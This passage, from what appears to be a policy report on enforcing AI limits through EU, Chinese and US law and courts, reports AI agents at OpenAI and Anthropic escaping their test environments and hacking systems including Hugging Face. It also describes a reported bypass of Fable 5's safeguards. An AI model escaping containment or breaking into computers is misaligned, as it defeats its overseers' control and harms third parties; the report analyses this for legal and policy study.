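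The European Commission can require a company to change its practices, restrict a model's sale in the EU, or have the company withdraw or recall the model. It can order a company to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". Before taking such steps, the AI Office may negotiate with the company, and the Commission can make any commitments the company offers binding. A promise like the one Anthropic dropped in February 2026 could become enforceable this way, and the company could no longer revise it alone.

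The maximum fine for these providers is 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage is the larger figure for any company with turnover above €500 million. OpenAI reportedly took in about $13 billion in 2025, so the ceiling for a fine imposed in 2026 would be

0.03 × $13 billion = $390 million

A fine of $390 million is 390 times the maximum for one violation of SB 53. A fine decided in 2027 would depend on 2026 revenue, which is likely to be much higher. Still, if the company stood to gain $300 million, as in the earlier invented example, a $390 million fine would deter it only if it thought the chance of having to pay was above 77%. The Commission must also show that the company acted intentionally or negligently.

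Losing the European market could cost a developer more than any fine, but a recall order applies only within the EU. It would not stop the company from running the same model in an American data centre, and it could not retrieve a model whose weights (the numbers that make it work) people have already downloaded. The power is therefore better suited to a product that harms its European customers than to a model that has escaped its developer's control.

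The AI Office also needs enough people to use these powers. According to Fortune (2026), the EU was adding 38 staff to monitor AI companies from Europe, the United States and China. The Commission had also launched an online tool for whistleblowers, which may be as valuable as the extra staff because employees often know about a problem long before a regulator knows to ask about it.

### The OpenAI and Anthropic inquiries

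OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about hacks by their AI agents before announcing them publicly, according to officials cited in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers days later and first used them at the end of August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One set required more than 30 companies to explain how they comply with copyright rules and to summarise their training data. The other set asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release.

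In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology, said the questions about security covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office reportedly found them insufficient.

On 6 November the AI Office sent the two companies further questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe and which models were responsible, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Virkkunen said the companies had filed incident reports, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

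On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited anonymous sources as saying that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, or possibly in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies. Some outlets, including Punto Informatico in *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, had described an investigation as under way since October, but as of early December the Commission had not announced one. If it opens proceedings, it must give each company its preliminary findings and a chance to respond before imposing a fine.

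### Does the research exemption cover the break-ins?

The Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before its release, except for "testing in real world conditions". Since the break-ins happened during tests, the companies may be able to argue that the Commission has no authority over them. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026) that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, and that its drafters never foresaw agents escaping during a test. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes him as saying it is "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as one that its developer has put into service.

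The definitions in the Act support him. A company places a model on the market by supplying it commercially and puts a system into service by supplying it for its intended purpose, and breaking into Hugging Face was neither of these. The exception for real-world testing does not help the Commission much either, because the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory.

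A Commission official told Euronews, on condition of anonymity, that the AI Office would not enforce the Act during testing. The Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as the official said had happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares this to a virus leaking from a laboratory, but the comparison weakens its position because governments regulate how laboratories contain viruses before any leak. On the official's account, the AI Office would not act against a developer with a badly secured test environment until a model escaped and affected the EU market.

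The Commission has two better arguments. First, the exemption covers only activity before a model's release, so it does not protect tests of a model already on sale. That may be why the AI Office asked which models were involved. Second, Article 55 requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale or use. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission is considering a similar argument and could treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research.

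The argument from Article 55 is plausible for a company's released models, but Scannell's reading seems more natural for a model that nobody outside the company could buy. If the EU's courts agree with him, the Commission could regulate a dangerous model only once the developer had decided to sell it. Legislators could close this gap by amending the exemption, but they left it in place when they amended the Act, just before OpenAI disclosed its break-in that July.

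### Military and national security uses

The Act also exempts AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army, an intelligence service or a private contractor. EU governments have always insisted on keeping control of national security, and the Act confirms that it does not affect their powers in that area.

As a result, the AI Act would not have imposed either of the limits Anthropic wanted in its contract with the Department of War. The Act does not stop a European army from deploying an autonomous weapon, or an intelligence service from running live facial recognition in a city centre. If the police used the same cameras to look for shoplifters, they would breach Article 5. A government therefore has some incentive to describe policing as national security. The word "exclusively" limits this tactic, because a system that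 is also used for ordinary police work loses the exemption. But outsiders would find that use hard to prove if it were secret.

### China's route

China's main AI regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). It and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023. The measures forbid AI services from generating pornography, some kinds of false information, and content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, endangers national security or promotes terrorism. These are limits on AI behaviour, and several exist to protect the Communist Party's rule. A European or American court would probably strike down the political limits as censorship.

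Providers of public AI services that could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which in practice works as prior approval. The CAC had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025. A technical standard for the assessment lists 31 risks and sets numerical tests. One requires a model to refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse. Neither the AI Act nor the American state laws set such an exact test for a general-purpose model, but the test does not impose an absolute limit, since a model can pass while answering up to 5% of those questions.

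The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and its local branches can inspect a service and demand an explanation of its training data and algorithms. If the service breaks the rules, they can warn the provider or order it to fix the violation, and in serious cases they can suspend the service. The Cybersecurity Law and other statutes add fines and the power to close a website. The CAC can also have noncompliant foreign services blocked.

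In 2024 the CAC's branch in Chongqing's Nanchuan district acted against a small website called Kaishanhou AI Writing Master for generating prohibited content. It gave the operator a formal warning, ordered an overhaul of the site's content checks and suspended the AI writing function for 15 days. In June 2025 the CAC announced that the first stage of a larger campaign, against the misuse of AI, had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, including apps and agents. European authorities have no comparable enforcement record under Article 5.

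But the Interim Measures do not apply to organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. An agent that escaped from a Chinese laboratory would therefore raise the same question about testing that the Commission now faces. The CAC could probably find grounds in the Cybersecurity Law to act, and few companies would dispute its authority.

China has no comprehensive AI statute. The State Council, its cabinet, listed an AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then dropped it from the plan for 2025. On 3 November 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planning agency, said that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the news site ifeng. The announcement does not itself change any company's duties, but such standards could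 cover training and internal testing, which the Interim Measures leave out.

### Authority, independence and appeal

On paper, the EU divides authority more clearly than China does. A company can read the AI Act and learn which body may investigate it, what that body may demand and how large a fine it risks. The Act is less clear about where testing ends and release begins, and where policing ends and national security begins. In China, the CAC shares responsibility with several ministries, and its rules contain phrases broad enough to cover almost any politically awkward output. Yet the CAC has acted against thousands of products, while the Commission is still reading the replies to its questions. So far, broad discretion has made China's limits easier to enforce than the EU's, which rest on precise statutory powers, but it has also made it harder for companies to know in advance what China's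 limits are.

Neither regulator is fully independent of government. The CAC is also the office of a Communist Party commission that Xi Jinping chairs, and it exists to carry out Party policy. It cannot in practice enforce a limit against the leadership, so Chinese red lines on AI restrain companies and citizens far more than the state. The AI Office is part of the Commission, which also proposes EU laws and negotiates trade with the United States. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms, and proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could raise tensions further, according to Bloomberg's report. A commissioner who wants a trade deal might prefer to settle such a case quietly. The Act requires national authorities to act independently and impartially, but some are ordinary government agencies.

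The EU and China differ most in the right to appeal. A company can challenge a Commission decision in the EU's courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. In 2022, for example, the EU's General Court annulled a €1.06 billion competition fine that the Commission had imposed on the chipmaker Intel 13 years earlier. In China a company can sue the CAC under the Administrative Litigation Law, and a court can overturn a penalty. But a court cannot strike down the Interim Measures, and judges work under the Party's leadership. Large companies seldom sue. In 2022 the CAC fined the ride-hailing company Didi 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) for breaking data laws, a year after ordering its app out of Chinese app stores. Didi thanked the regulator and accepted the decision.

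A right of appeal makes it harder for a regulator to abuse a limit, and it need not delay enforcement. An appeal to the EU's courts does not automatically suspend the Commission's decision. A developer ordered to withdraw a model would have to comply while its case went on, unless it persuaded a judge that doing so would cause it serious and irreparable harm.

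## Executive action: export controls, directives and procurement

The United States has no AI regulator with powers like the European Commission's. Yet in June 2026 the Commerce Department used a 2018 export-control law to get Anthropic to withdraw its two most capable models worldwide within hours. The department needed no new legislation because Congress has delegated broad economic and security powers to the executive over many decades, usually with other technologies in mind.

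| Tool | Legal source | What officials can do | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Require a licence before a company sends a technology abroad or releases it to foreign nationals | Do not restrict what Americans do with a model at home |
| Priority orders and industry surveys | Defense Production Act of 1950 | Make companies fill defence orders first and answer questions about their business | Compel supply and disclosure, but ban nothing |
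| Procurement rules | Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949 and later purchasing laws | Set conditions on what agencies buy | Bind only companies that want government business |
| Internal directives | Statutes that put each secretary in charge of a department | Tell officials how they may use AI | The department can change or waive them |

The Defense Production Act can help the government enforce a limit on AI or break one. President Biden's October 2023 AI order used the Act's survey power to require developers training models with more than 10²⁶ operations to report their training plans, security measures and safety-test results. Such reports make a breach easier to detect. In February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act's power over orders to get Claude without Anthropic's two restrictions. He might have failed, because Commerce Department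 rules generally let a supplier reject a priority order if the buyer refuses the supplier's regular terms of sale or if the supplier does not sell the item. Anthropic could have argued that it did not sell an unrestricted Claude. But the Commerce Department can override those exceptions, and no court appears to have decided whether the Act could force a developer to retrain a model.

Procurement rules are legally safer for the government, which is free to choose what it buys. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order against agencies using models with "ideological biases or social agendas", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). A developer can ignore that order if it gives up federal sales. The supply chain risk designations against Anthropic were a much harsher use of the government's buying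 power, because they also affected contractors.

### The controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asked developers to let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the scheme is voluntary and applies to "covered frontier models", which the order does not define. Agencies had until 1 August to develop a classified test of cyber capabilities that would determine which models are covered. The law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* notes that the order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing. But this disclaimer covers only one section of the order and does not affect the Commerce Department's existing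 licensing powers.

Ten days later the department used those powers. Anthropic had recently released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with some safeguards removed. According to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), a researcher at Amazon, which is an investor in Anthropic, reported a way to bypass Fable's safeguards that might help attackers, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the report to the administration. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused.

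At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. Under US law, releasing a controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil counts as exporting it to that person's home country (a "deemed export"). Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, reports that they were down by midnight. Anthropic had a strong incentive to comply, because a wilful breach of export controls can bring a $1 million fine and 20 years in prison, and the government could have tried to treat each foreign user as a separate breach.

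Anthropic complied but disputed the danger. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had received only verbal evidence of the problem. As the company understood it, the technique was to ask Fable to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws in it. This had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Anthropic argued that if officials applied the same standard to every developer, nobody could release a new frontier model.

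In a second letter, on 26 June, Lutnick allowed organisations listed in an annex to use Mythos 5 without a licence. The exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, points out that the letter did not cover Fable, so Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first.

Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models and deal with them, and to tell the government about malicious activity. It also agreed to "work diligently" with the government on protocols, standards and releases for Mythos, Fable and future models, according to The Indian Express (2026). This gave the administration some influence over models it had never restricted. TechCentral reports that Lutnick kept the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed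 or Anthropic broke its commitments. That threat gives the commitments more force than an ordinary pledge. But it is hard to say what would breach a promise to work diligently, and Lutnick would decide whether Anthropic had breached it.

### OpenAI's limited release

The White House's offices for cybersecurity and for science policy asked OpenAI to limit the rollout of its next model, GPT-5.6, but invoked no statute. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before its release.

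OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for a month. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the company thought it might have to stagger the release, but did not expect the government to approve each customer and limit the number to about 20 at launch. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer", Quartz (2026) reports. The limited preview began on 26 June, the day Lutnick partly reopened Mythos. In early July, the German broadcaster DW reported that a general launch was coming.

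OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's situation, according to Fortune (2026). It could legally have refused, but its main rival's best models had been offline for two weeks, and OpenAI had good reason to think that a refusal might bring it a similar letter. Constellation Research's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 in limited preview pending US goverment sign off* reproduces the launch statement, in which OpenAI objected to this kind of access process becoming the long-term default, saying it keeps good tools from users, including people who defend networks. An informal request is also harder to contest than an order, because a court has no formal decision to cancel.

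### Is access through the cloud an export?

The Export Control Reform Act clearly covers a model's weights. Anthropic would be exporting the weights of Mythos 5 if it sent them to a server in another country, and giving a foreign engineer in San Francisco access to them would probably be a deemed export. Controlling the weights would not affect ordinary customers, who never receive them. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, adds that such a control could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

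The Commerce Department went much further by controlling any foreign national's access to the running model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines whether that was lawful. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code. A Fable user gets answers to prompts without seeing the weights, the architecture or the code. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release. It has also traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules.

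The government's best reply is that giving a rival access to a model can amount to releasing its technology, because the rival can extract it by distillation, which means putting a huge number of questions to the model and training another on the answers. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese developers copy its models' abilities this way. But under the same rules, showing a foreigner object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. Distillation is also laborious, and very few of the people who lost access to Fable were attempting it.

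Rozenshtein suggests a different theory, that a model's answer might be an export in its own right if it helped someone build certain hacking tools. The rules define technology to include information necessary for developing controlled items, and some hacking tools are controlled items. That could justify blocking certain answers, but Lutnick imposed his licence requirement on the models themselves. To defend a total ban on this basis, the department would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to catch the dangerous answers, which was what the two sides disagreed about.

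The provisions that Lutnick cited also give his letter little support. One regulation deals with military-intelligence uses in countries including China, Russia and Venezuela, but his letter also covered civilians in other countries, such as France. He also cited a section of the 2018 Act on interim controls for emerging technology essential to national security. This fits the subject better, but it still requires an export to control. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use American technology remotely. Many members evidently thought that existing law did not clearly cover such use.

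The Trump administration had also abandoned a rule that would have given part of its order a firmer legal basis. In its last weeks, the Biden administration added the weights of advanced models to the list of controlled technologies. Trump's Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind that rule, saying it "would have stifled American innovation".

No court appears to have ruled on any of this. Anthropic negotiated, which made commercial sense because each day offline cost it revenue. Another company, Legion Legaltech, sued in Washington on 23 June, arguing among other things that Fable's answers are "informational materials", which a separate sanctions law protects from control. Lutnick lifted the restrictions a week later, and judges usually dismiss a challenge to an order that is no longer in force. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts the department's decisions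 from the statute people ordinarily use to challenge agencies. A plaintiff would therefore have to show that Lutnick violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded his powers, which is much harder than showing he acted unreasonably.

### Speed without published rules

The argument for acting this way is that a dangerous capability can do damage before regulators finish deliberating. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless sets out the government's side: export controls have always covered intangible technology, and if officials believe that a bypass gives foreigners access to cyber weapons, the cautious course is to stop the export first and settle the technical merits later. The controls also had some effect on safety. A source at Anthropic told Reuters that the company added a safeguard against the bypass before the models returned, but that the vulnerabilities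 in question had already been patched.

Acting first is defensible if somebody then decides whether the action was justified, but nobody did so in public. The letter became available only when Bloomberg obtained it, and Lutnick did not specify in it what was wrong with the models. The department has fairly regularly used private notices of this kind, which lawyers call "is informed" letters, to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) describes the breadth of this one as unprecedented. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to.

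Of the six parts of an enforceable limit, Lutnick's letter had a named party, an official with at least arguable authority and a severe sanction, but no rule. Anthropic could not have known beforehand which weakness in its safeguards would lead to controls, and OpenAI and Google could not learn from the letter how to avoid the same treatment. The government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable cyber abilities. Hegseth welcomed the controls as vindication for having removed Anthropic from the Pentagon. This doesn't prove that the motive was political, but published criteria would have made that suspicion much easier to dismiss.

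Letting officials pick the permitted customers also gave companies good reason to stay on friendly terms with the administration. A bank with access to Mythos 5 could search its own systems for flaws while a competitor waited, with no published standard to meet and no obvious way to appeal. Days before the letter, Dario Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block a model that independent assessors find unacceptably dangerous, with safeguards against favouritism. The Commerce Department used roughly that power, but without the assessors or the safeguards.

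*Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026) reports that Kessler told Congress the controls were a step towards objective standards across the government. If agencies keep those standards classified, as the June order provides for its cyber test, developers may learn what they are while the public does not.

Export controls also don't work on models whose weights anyone can download, and they can't stop people from using a Chinese model with the same abilities as an American one. The R Street Institute argues more broadly that export controls work only where a physical chokepoint exists. That seems too strong for a model like Fable, which runs on servers its developer controls, and Anthropic's overnight shutdown is good evidence against the claim.

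### Limits the executive sets for itself

The executive's best-known limit on its own use of AI is Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons. The Pentagon first issued it in 2012, and the current public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect that January. It calls for appropriate human judgment over the use of force and requires senior officials to approve most new kinds of autonomous weapon before development begins and again before deployment. The deputy secretary of defense can waive that senior review, but not the legal review, when the military need is urgent.

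This is a procedure rather than a ban. When the department released the 2023 version, Michael Horowitz, the official responsible, said that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", Breaking Defense reported. Its definition of a weapon system may also leave out much of the current technology. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the definition should be updated to count software as a weapon system itself if it combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike.

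The secretary can discipline an officer who ignores the directive, and the department's inspector general can investigate. Outsiders can do very little, because courts rarely let private parties enforce an agency's internal instructions, and a soldier or civilian harmed by an autonomous weapon would struggle to find out whether anyone had reviewed it. In 2023 DefenseScoop repeatedly asked the Pentagon whether any weapon had gone through the review process and could not get an answer. Congress has since required reports on approvals, which makes violations easier to detect but gives its committees no veto.

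The secretary can also rewrite the rule. On 5 June 2026 Trump signed a national security memorandum that gave Hegseth 90 days to update the directive and told him to review it every year. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth with concerns about a rushed revision, especially one that shortened testing or reduced human judgment. His six questions include how the new version would prevent friendly fire and protect civilians in countries that host US forces (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). He asked for answers by 26 June, but a single senator cannot compel them. The 90 days ran out on 3 September, and the department does not appear to have published a replacement by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest public version. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports an attempt to put rules into statute, which a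 secretary could not rewrite.

The Department of Homeland Security has kept a firmer ban but weakened it by allowing waivers. Its internal policy forbids improper large-scale monitoring or tracking of individuals with AI. A revision that took effect in September 2026 left this ban almost unchanged but let the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement, "including prohibited uses". According to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*, the officer must consult relevant officials, document the reasons and stay within the law and government-wide policy. FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* quotes Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, who objects that a waiver needs no independent review, no notice to Congress or the public, and no expiry date. That same month Immigration and Customs Enforcement, part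 of the department, awarded a $125 million contract for services that could monitor a million people. The agency says it will check any use of AI under the contract against the policy, but the chief AI officer could waive any requirement that a use failed to meet.

### How quickly a president can undo it

Trump revoked Biden's AI order, along with many others, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He needed no vote, evidence or consultation to do so. Three days later he signed another order, reproduced by CustomsMobile, telling officials to review every policy, regulation and action taken under Biden's order.

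The reporting duty for large training runs ended when Trump revoked Biden's order. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent regulation to collect the reports, but never finished it. A regulation would have taken longer to repeal than an order. The AI Safety Institute, which the department had set up to test models, continued under a new name because the new administration found its work useful. PPC Land (2026) notes that the order of June 2026 closely resembles the review that Trump abolished 17 months earlier, except that it is voluntary. Developers had no federal duty to report during those 17 months, and the next president can cancel the new scheme as easily as Trump cancelled the old one.

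Executive action is easy to reverse, which helps when the action was a mistake. Lutnick could restore Fable 5 with one letter once he was satisfied, whereas Congress might have needed months to repeal a badly drafted ban. But being easy to reverse seriously weakens a red line, because a developer planning a model two years ahead has little reason to build its safeguards around an order that may not outlast the next election.

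### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on social media on 4 October 2026, five days after the White House accord. Jay Clayton leads the group, which reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* also names Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson; Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael, who led the Pentagon's side of the dispute with Anthropic.

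It is to coordinate federal policy and deal with companies, infrastructure operators and public-interest and religious groups. Trump gave no sign in his announcement of what authority it has, and nothing the White House had released by then gave it a role in enforcing the accord. It has since agreed deadlines with the signatories, but it has no announced power to fine a company, demand documents or stop a release.

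A president cannot give such a group those powers by creating it, because Congress has delegated them to particular officials and agencies. Some of its members hold powers through their own jobs. The Treasury can impose sanctions on foreign companies, and the Federal Trade Commission can pursue a developer that deceives consumers about its safeguards. The group could speed up enforcement by coordinating these agencies, though each would still need grounds under its own statute. Clayton has said the group will examine existing law and consider what Congress could do, and has pointed to finance, where regulators and the industry worked out risk models together. Those regulators also had statutory power over the banks, which Clayton's group lacks over AI developers.

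## Courts: who can sue and what judges can order

Courts enforce limits on AI against companies and individuals. They also check whether officials have stayed within their powers, as two federal courts did when Anthropic challenged the government's measures against it. In both roles, judges rarely set the limits themselves. They need an existing rule, which may come from a statute, a contract, a constitutional right or the common law (duties that judges have developed case by case). A judge who thinks a model is too dangerous to release, but finds no rule against releasing it, has to allow the release.

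Even when a court blocks an order, officials may be able to issue a similar one. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the Interior Department suspended deepwater drilling for six months. A federal judge blocked the suspension because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. *The Law of Stop*, by the law professor Oren Perez (2026), recounts that the department then issued a second suspension with the same effect. The judge held the department in contempt, but an appeals court reversed that finding because the injunction covered only the first suspension.

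Courts have seldom stopped an AI system. Perez used two language models to classify incidents from a public database of AI harms, with a final sample of 1,213. The system was halted in 241 of these incidents, but by a court order in only 41. Of those orders, 28 rested on public-law grounds, such as constitutional or human rights. In 2022, for example, a Brazilian court halted facial recognition in the São Paulo metro. The other 13 rested on private claims such as negligence or breach of contract. The database contains only publicly reported incidents, so these proportions are rough.

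### A suit to stop a release

Suppose an employee of an AI developer tells a state's attorney general that the company will release a new model in three weeks. The employee says that in internal tests, the model gave novices working instructions for making a dangerous virus. The state has no law on frontier models, and the attorney general wants a judge to block the release.

The attorney general needs standing, the right to bring a particular dispute to court. In federal court, a plaintiff must show an actual or imminent injury that the defendant caused and that a ruling could remedy. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a federal surveillance law because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was about to intercept their communications. A resident who feared the virus would probably fail for a similar reason. An attorney general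 is in a better position because state consumer-protection laws usually let the office sue over a violation without showing that anyone lost money.

Private groups can sometimes sue too. On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to freeze the development of more advanced models at Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division, as announced in Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026). Their case, set out in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), relies on a California statute that private plaintiffs can use only if they lost money or property because of the unfair practice. California's Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organisation can meet this test by spending staff time countering a practice that threatens its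 mission. The nonprofits therefore have a reasonable chance of establishing standing to sue, but they would still have to show that the companies broke the law.

With no statute on frontier models, the attorney general has to find a legal claim elsewhere. If the developer has advertised the model as safe, a deception claim might succeed, but the obvious remedy would be to correct the advertising, not to block the release. Public nuisance fits better. This old common-law claim covers unreasonable interference with public health or safety, and a court can sometimes act on it before anyone is hurt. The nonprofits' lawyer, Matthew Platkin, argues that the companies create a public nuisance by knowingly building systems that pose catastrophic risks, according to Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech's Advanced, Unregulated, and 'Insane' AI*.

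States disagree about how far nuisance law extends. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, because it would not apply nuisance law to the sale of a lawful product. California's courts have applied it more broadly, and in 2017 an appeals court upheld nuisance liability for companies that had promoted lead paint. The attorney general's chances of winning a nuisance suit over an AI model might therefore depend more on the state's law than on the model involved.

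If the danger were hacking instead of a virus, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against computer break-ins, might apply. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI argues that prosecutors should test the Act against developers whose agents break into computers (it appears alongside the institute's related paper, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, 2026). Courts would first have to decide how to establish intent when no employee intended the break-in.

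The attorney general also needs evidence, and the developer holds the test results. An attorney general can usually subpoena documents before suing, but the company could contest the subpoena for longer than three weeks. Disclosure laws would be of limited help. The Institute for Law & AI points out that three of the four kinds of incident reportable under California's SB 53 must be reported only after physical harm has occurred. The report itself needs only basic details and a short description. The state might never learn of an alarming test result that harmed no one, so the case could depend on one employee's memory and willingness to testify.

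### Emergency and permanent orders

A judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, sometimes before hearing from the other side. In federal court such an order normally lasts up to 14 days. A preliminary injunction can last until the trial ends. To get one in federal court, under the Supreme Court's decision in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), a plaintiff must show that:

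1. it is likely to win the case;
2. it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order;
3. the balance of hardships favours it;
4. the order is in the public interest.

The second requirement would be hard for the attorney general to meet. Nobody has been hurt, and the developer will argue that its filters will stop users from obtaining the instructions. Suppose an expert testifies that the release would create a 1% chance of an attack that kills a million people. The expected toll is 10,000 deaths, but an attack with a 1% chance is not "likely" in the ordinary sense. In *Winter*, the Supreme Court held that a possibility of irreparable harm was not enough. The attorney general could argue that exposing the public to such a risk is itself a harm, but a judge might not agree.

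State courts often make injunctions easier for governments to get. In California, if the attorney general will probably win under a statute that authorises injunctions, the judge presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The defendant can rebut this presumption by showing that it would suffer grave or irreparable harm, as a developer with billions of dollars at stake in a release would certainly try to do.

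To get a permanent injunction, the plaintiff has to win the case, not just show that it is likely to win. In federal court it must usually also show that the injury is irreparable, that money would not be adequate compensation, and that the hardships and the public interest favour an order. The judge decides after hearing all the evidence, but a trial could take place two years after the model's release, and by then the developer may have replaced the model several times.

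### Florida's request to halt OpenAI

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has brought a case much like the invented one. He sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026, alleging that they had misled Floridians about ChatGPT's dangers. The defendants moved the case to federal court, but a federal judge sent it back in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). On 28 September Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction. The proposed order would bar OpenAI from developing any new model without independent safeguards and approval, and from offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026).

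Florida Attorney General Uthmeier argues that the state does not have to prove irreparable harm. According to WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026), he reasons that Florida's consumer-protection statute expressly authorises injunctions, so the state need only show a substantial likelihood of winning. To make up for the shortage of evidence, he quoted OpenAI's disclosures about its escaped agents and warnings from its leaders. That was resourceful, but if the motion succeeds, developers will have a reason to disclose less.

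The motion's main weakness is that the order it requests goes well beyond the alleged violations. A judge could accept that OpenAI misled parents and order warnings and age checks without restricting research in California. OpenAI has also paused training its most capable models, and could argue that this removes the emergency. Judges are often sceptical of that argument, because a defendant can resume once the case ends. The motion was still pending on 12 November, more than six weeks after Uthmeier filed it, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. By that point, the model in the invented case would have been on sale for three weeks.

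Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October, each in its own courts, over harm to young users and misleading claims about safety. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports that the states also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure they are aligned with human values. A court order in those words would be very hard to enforce.

### Contempt

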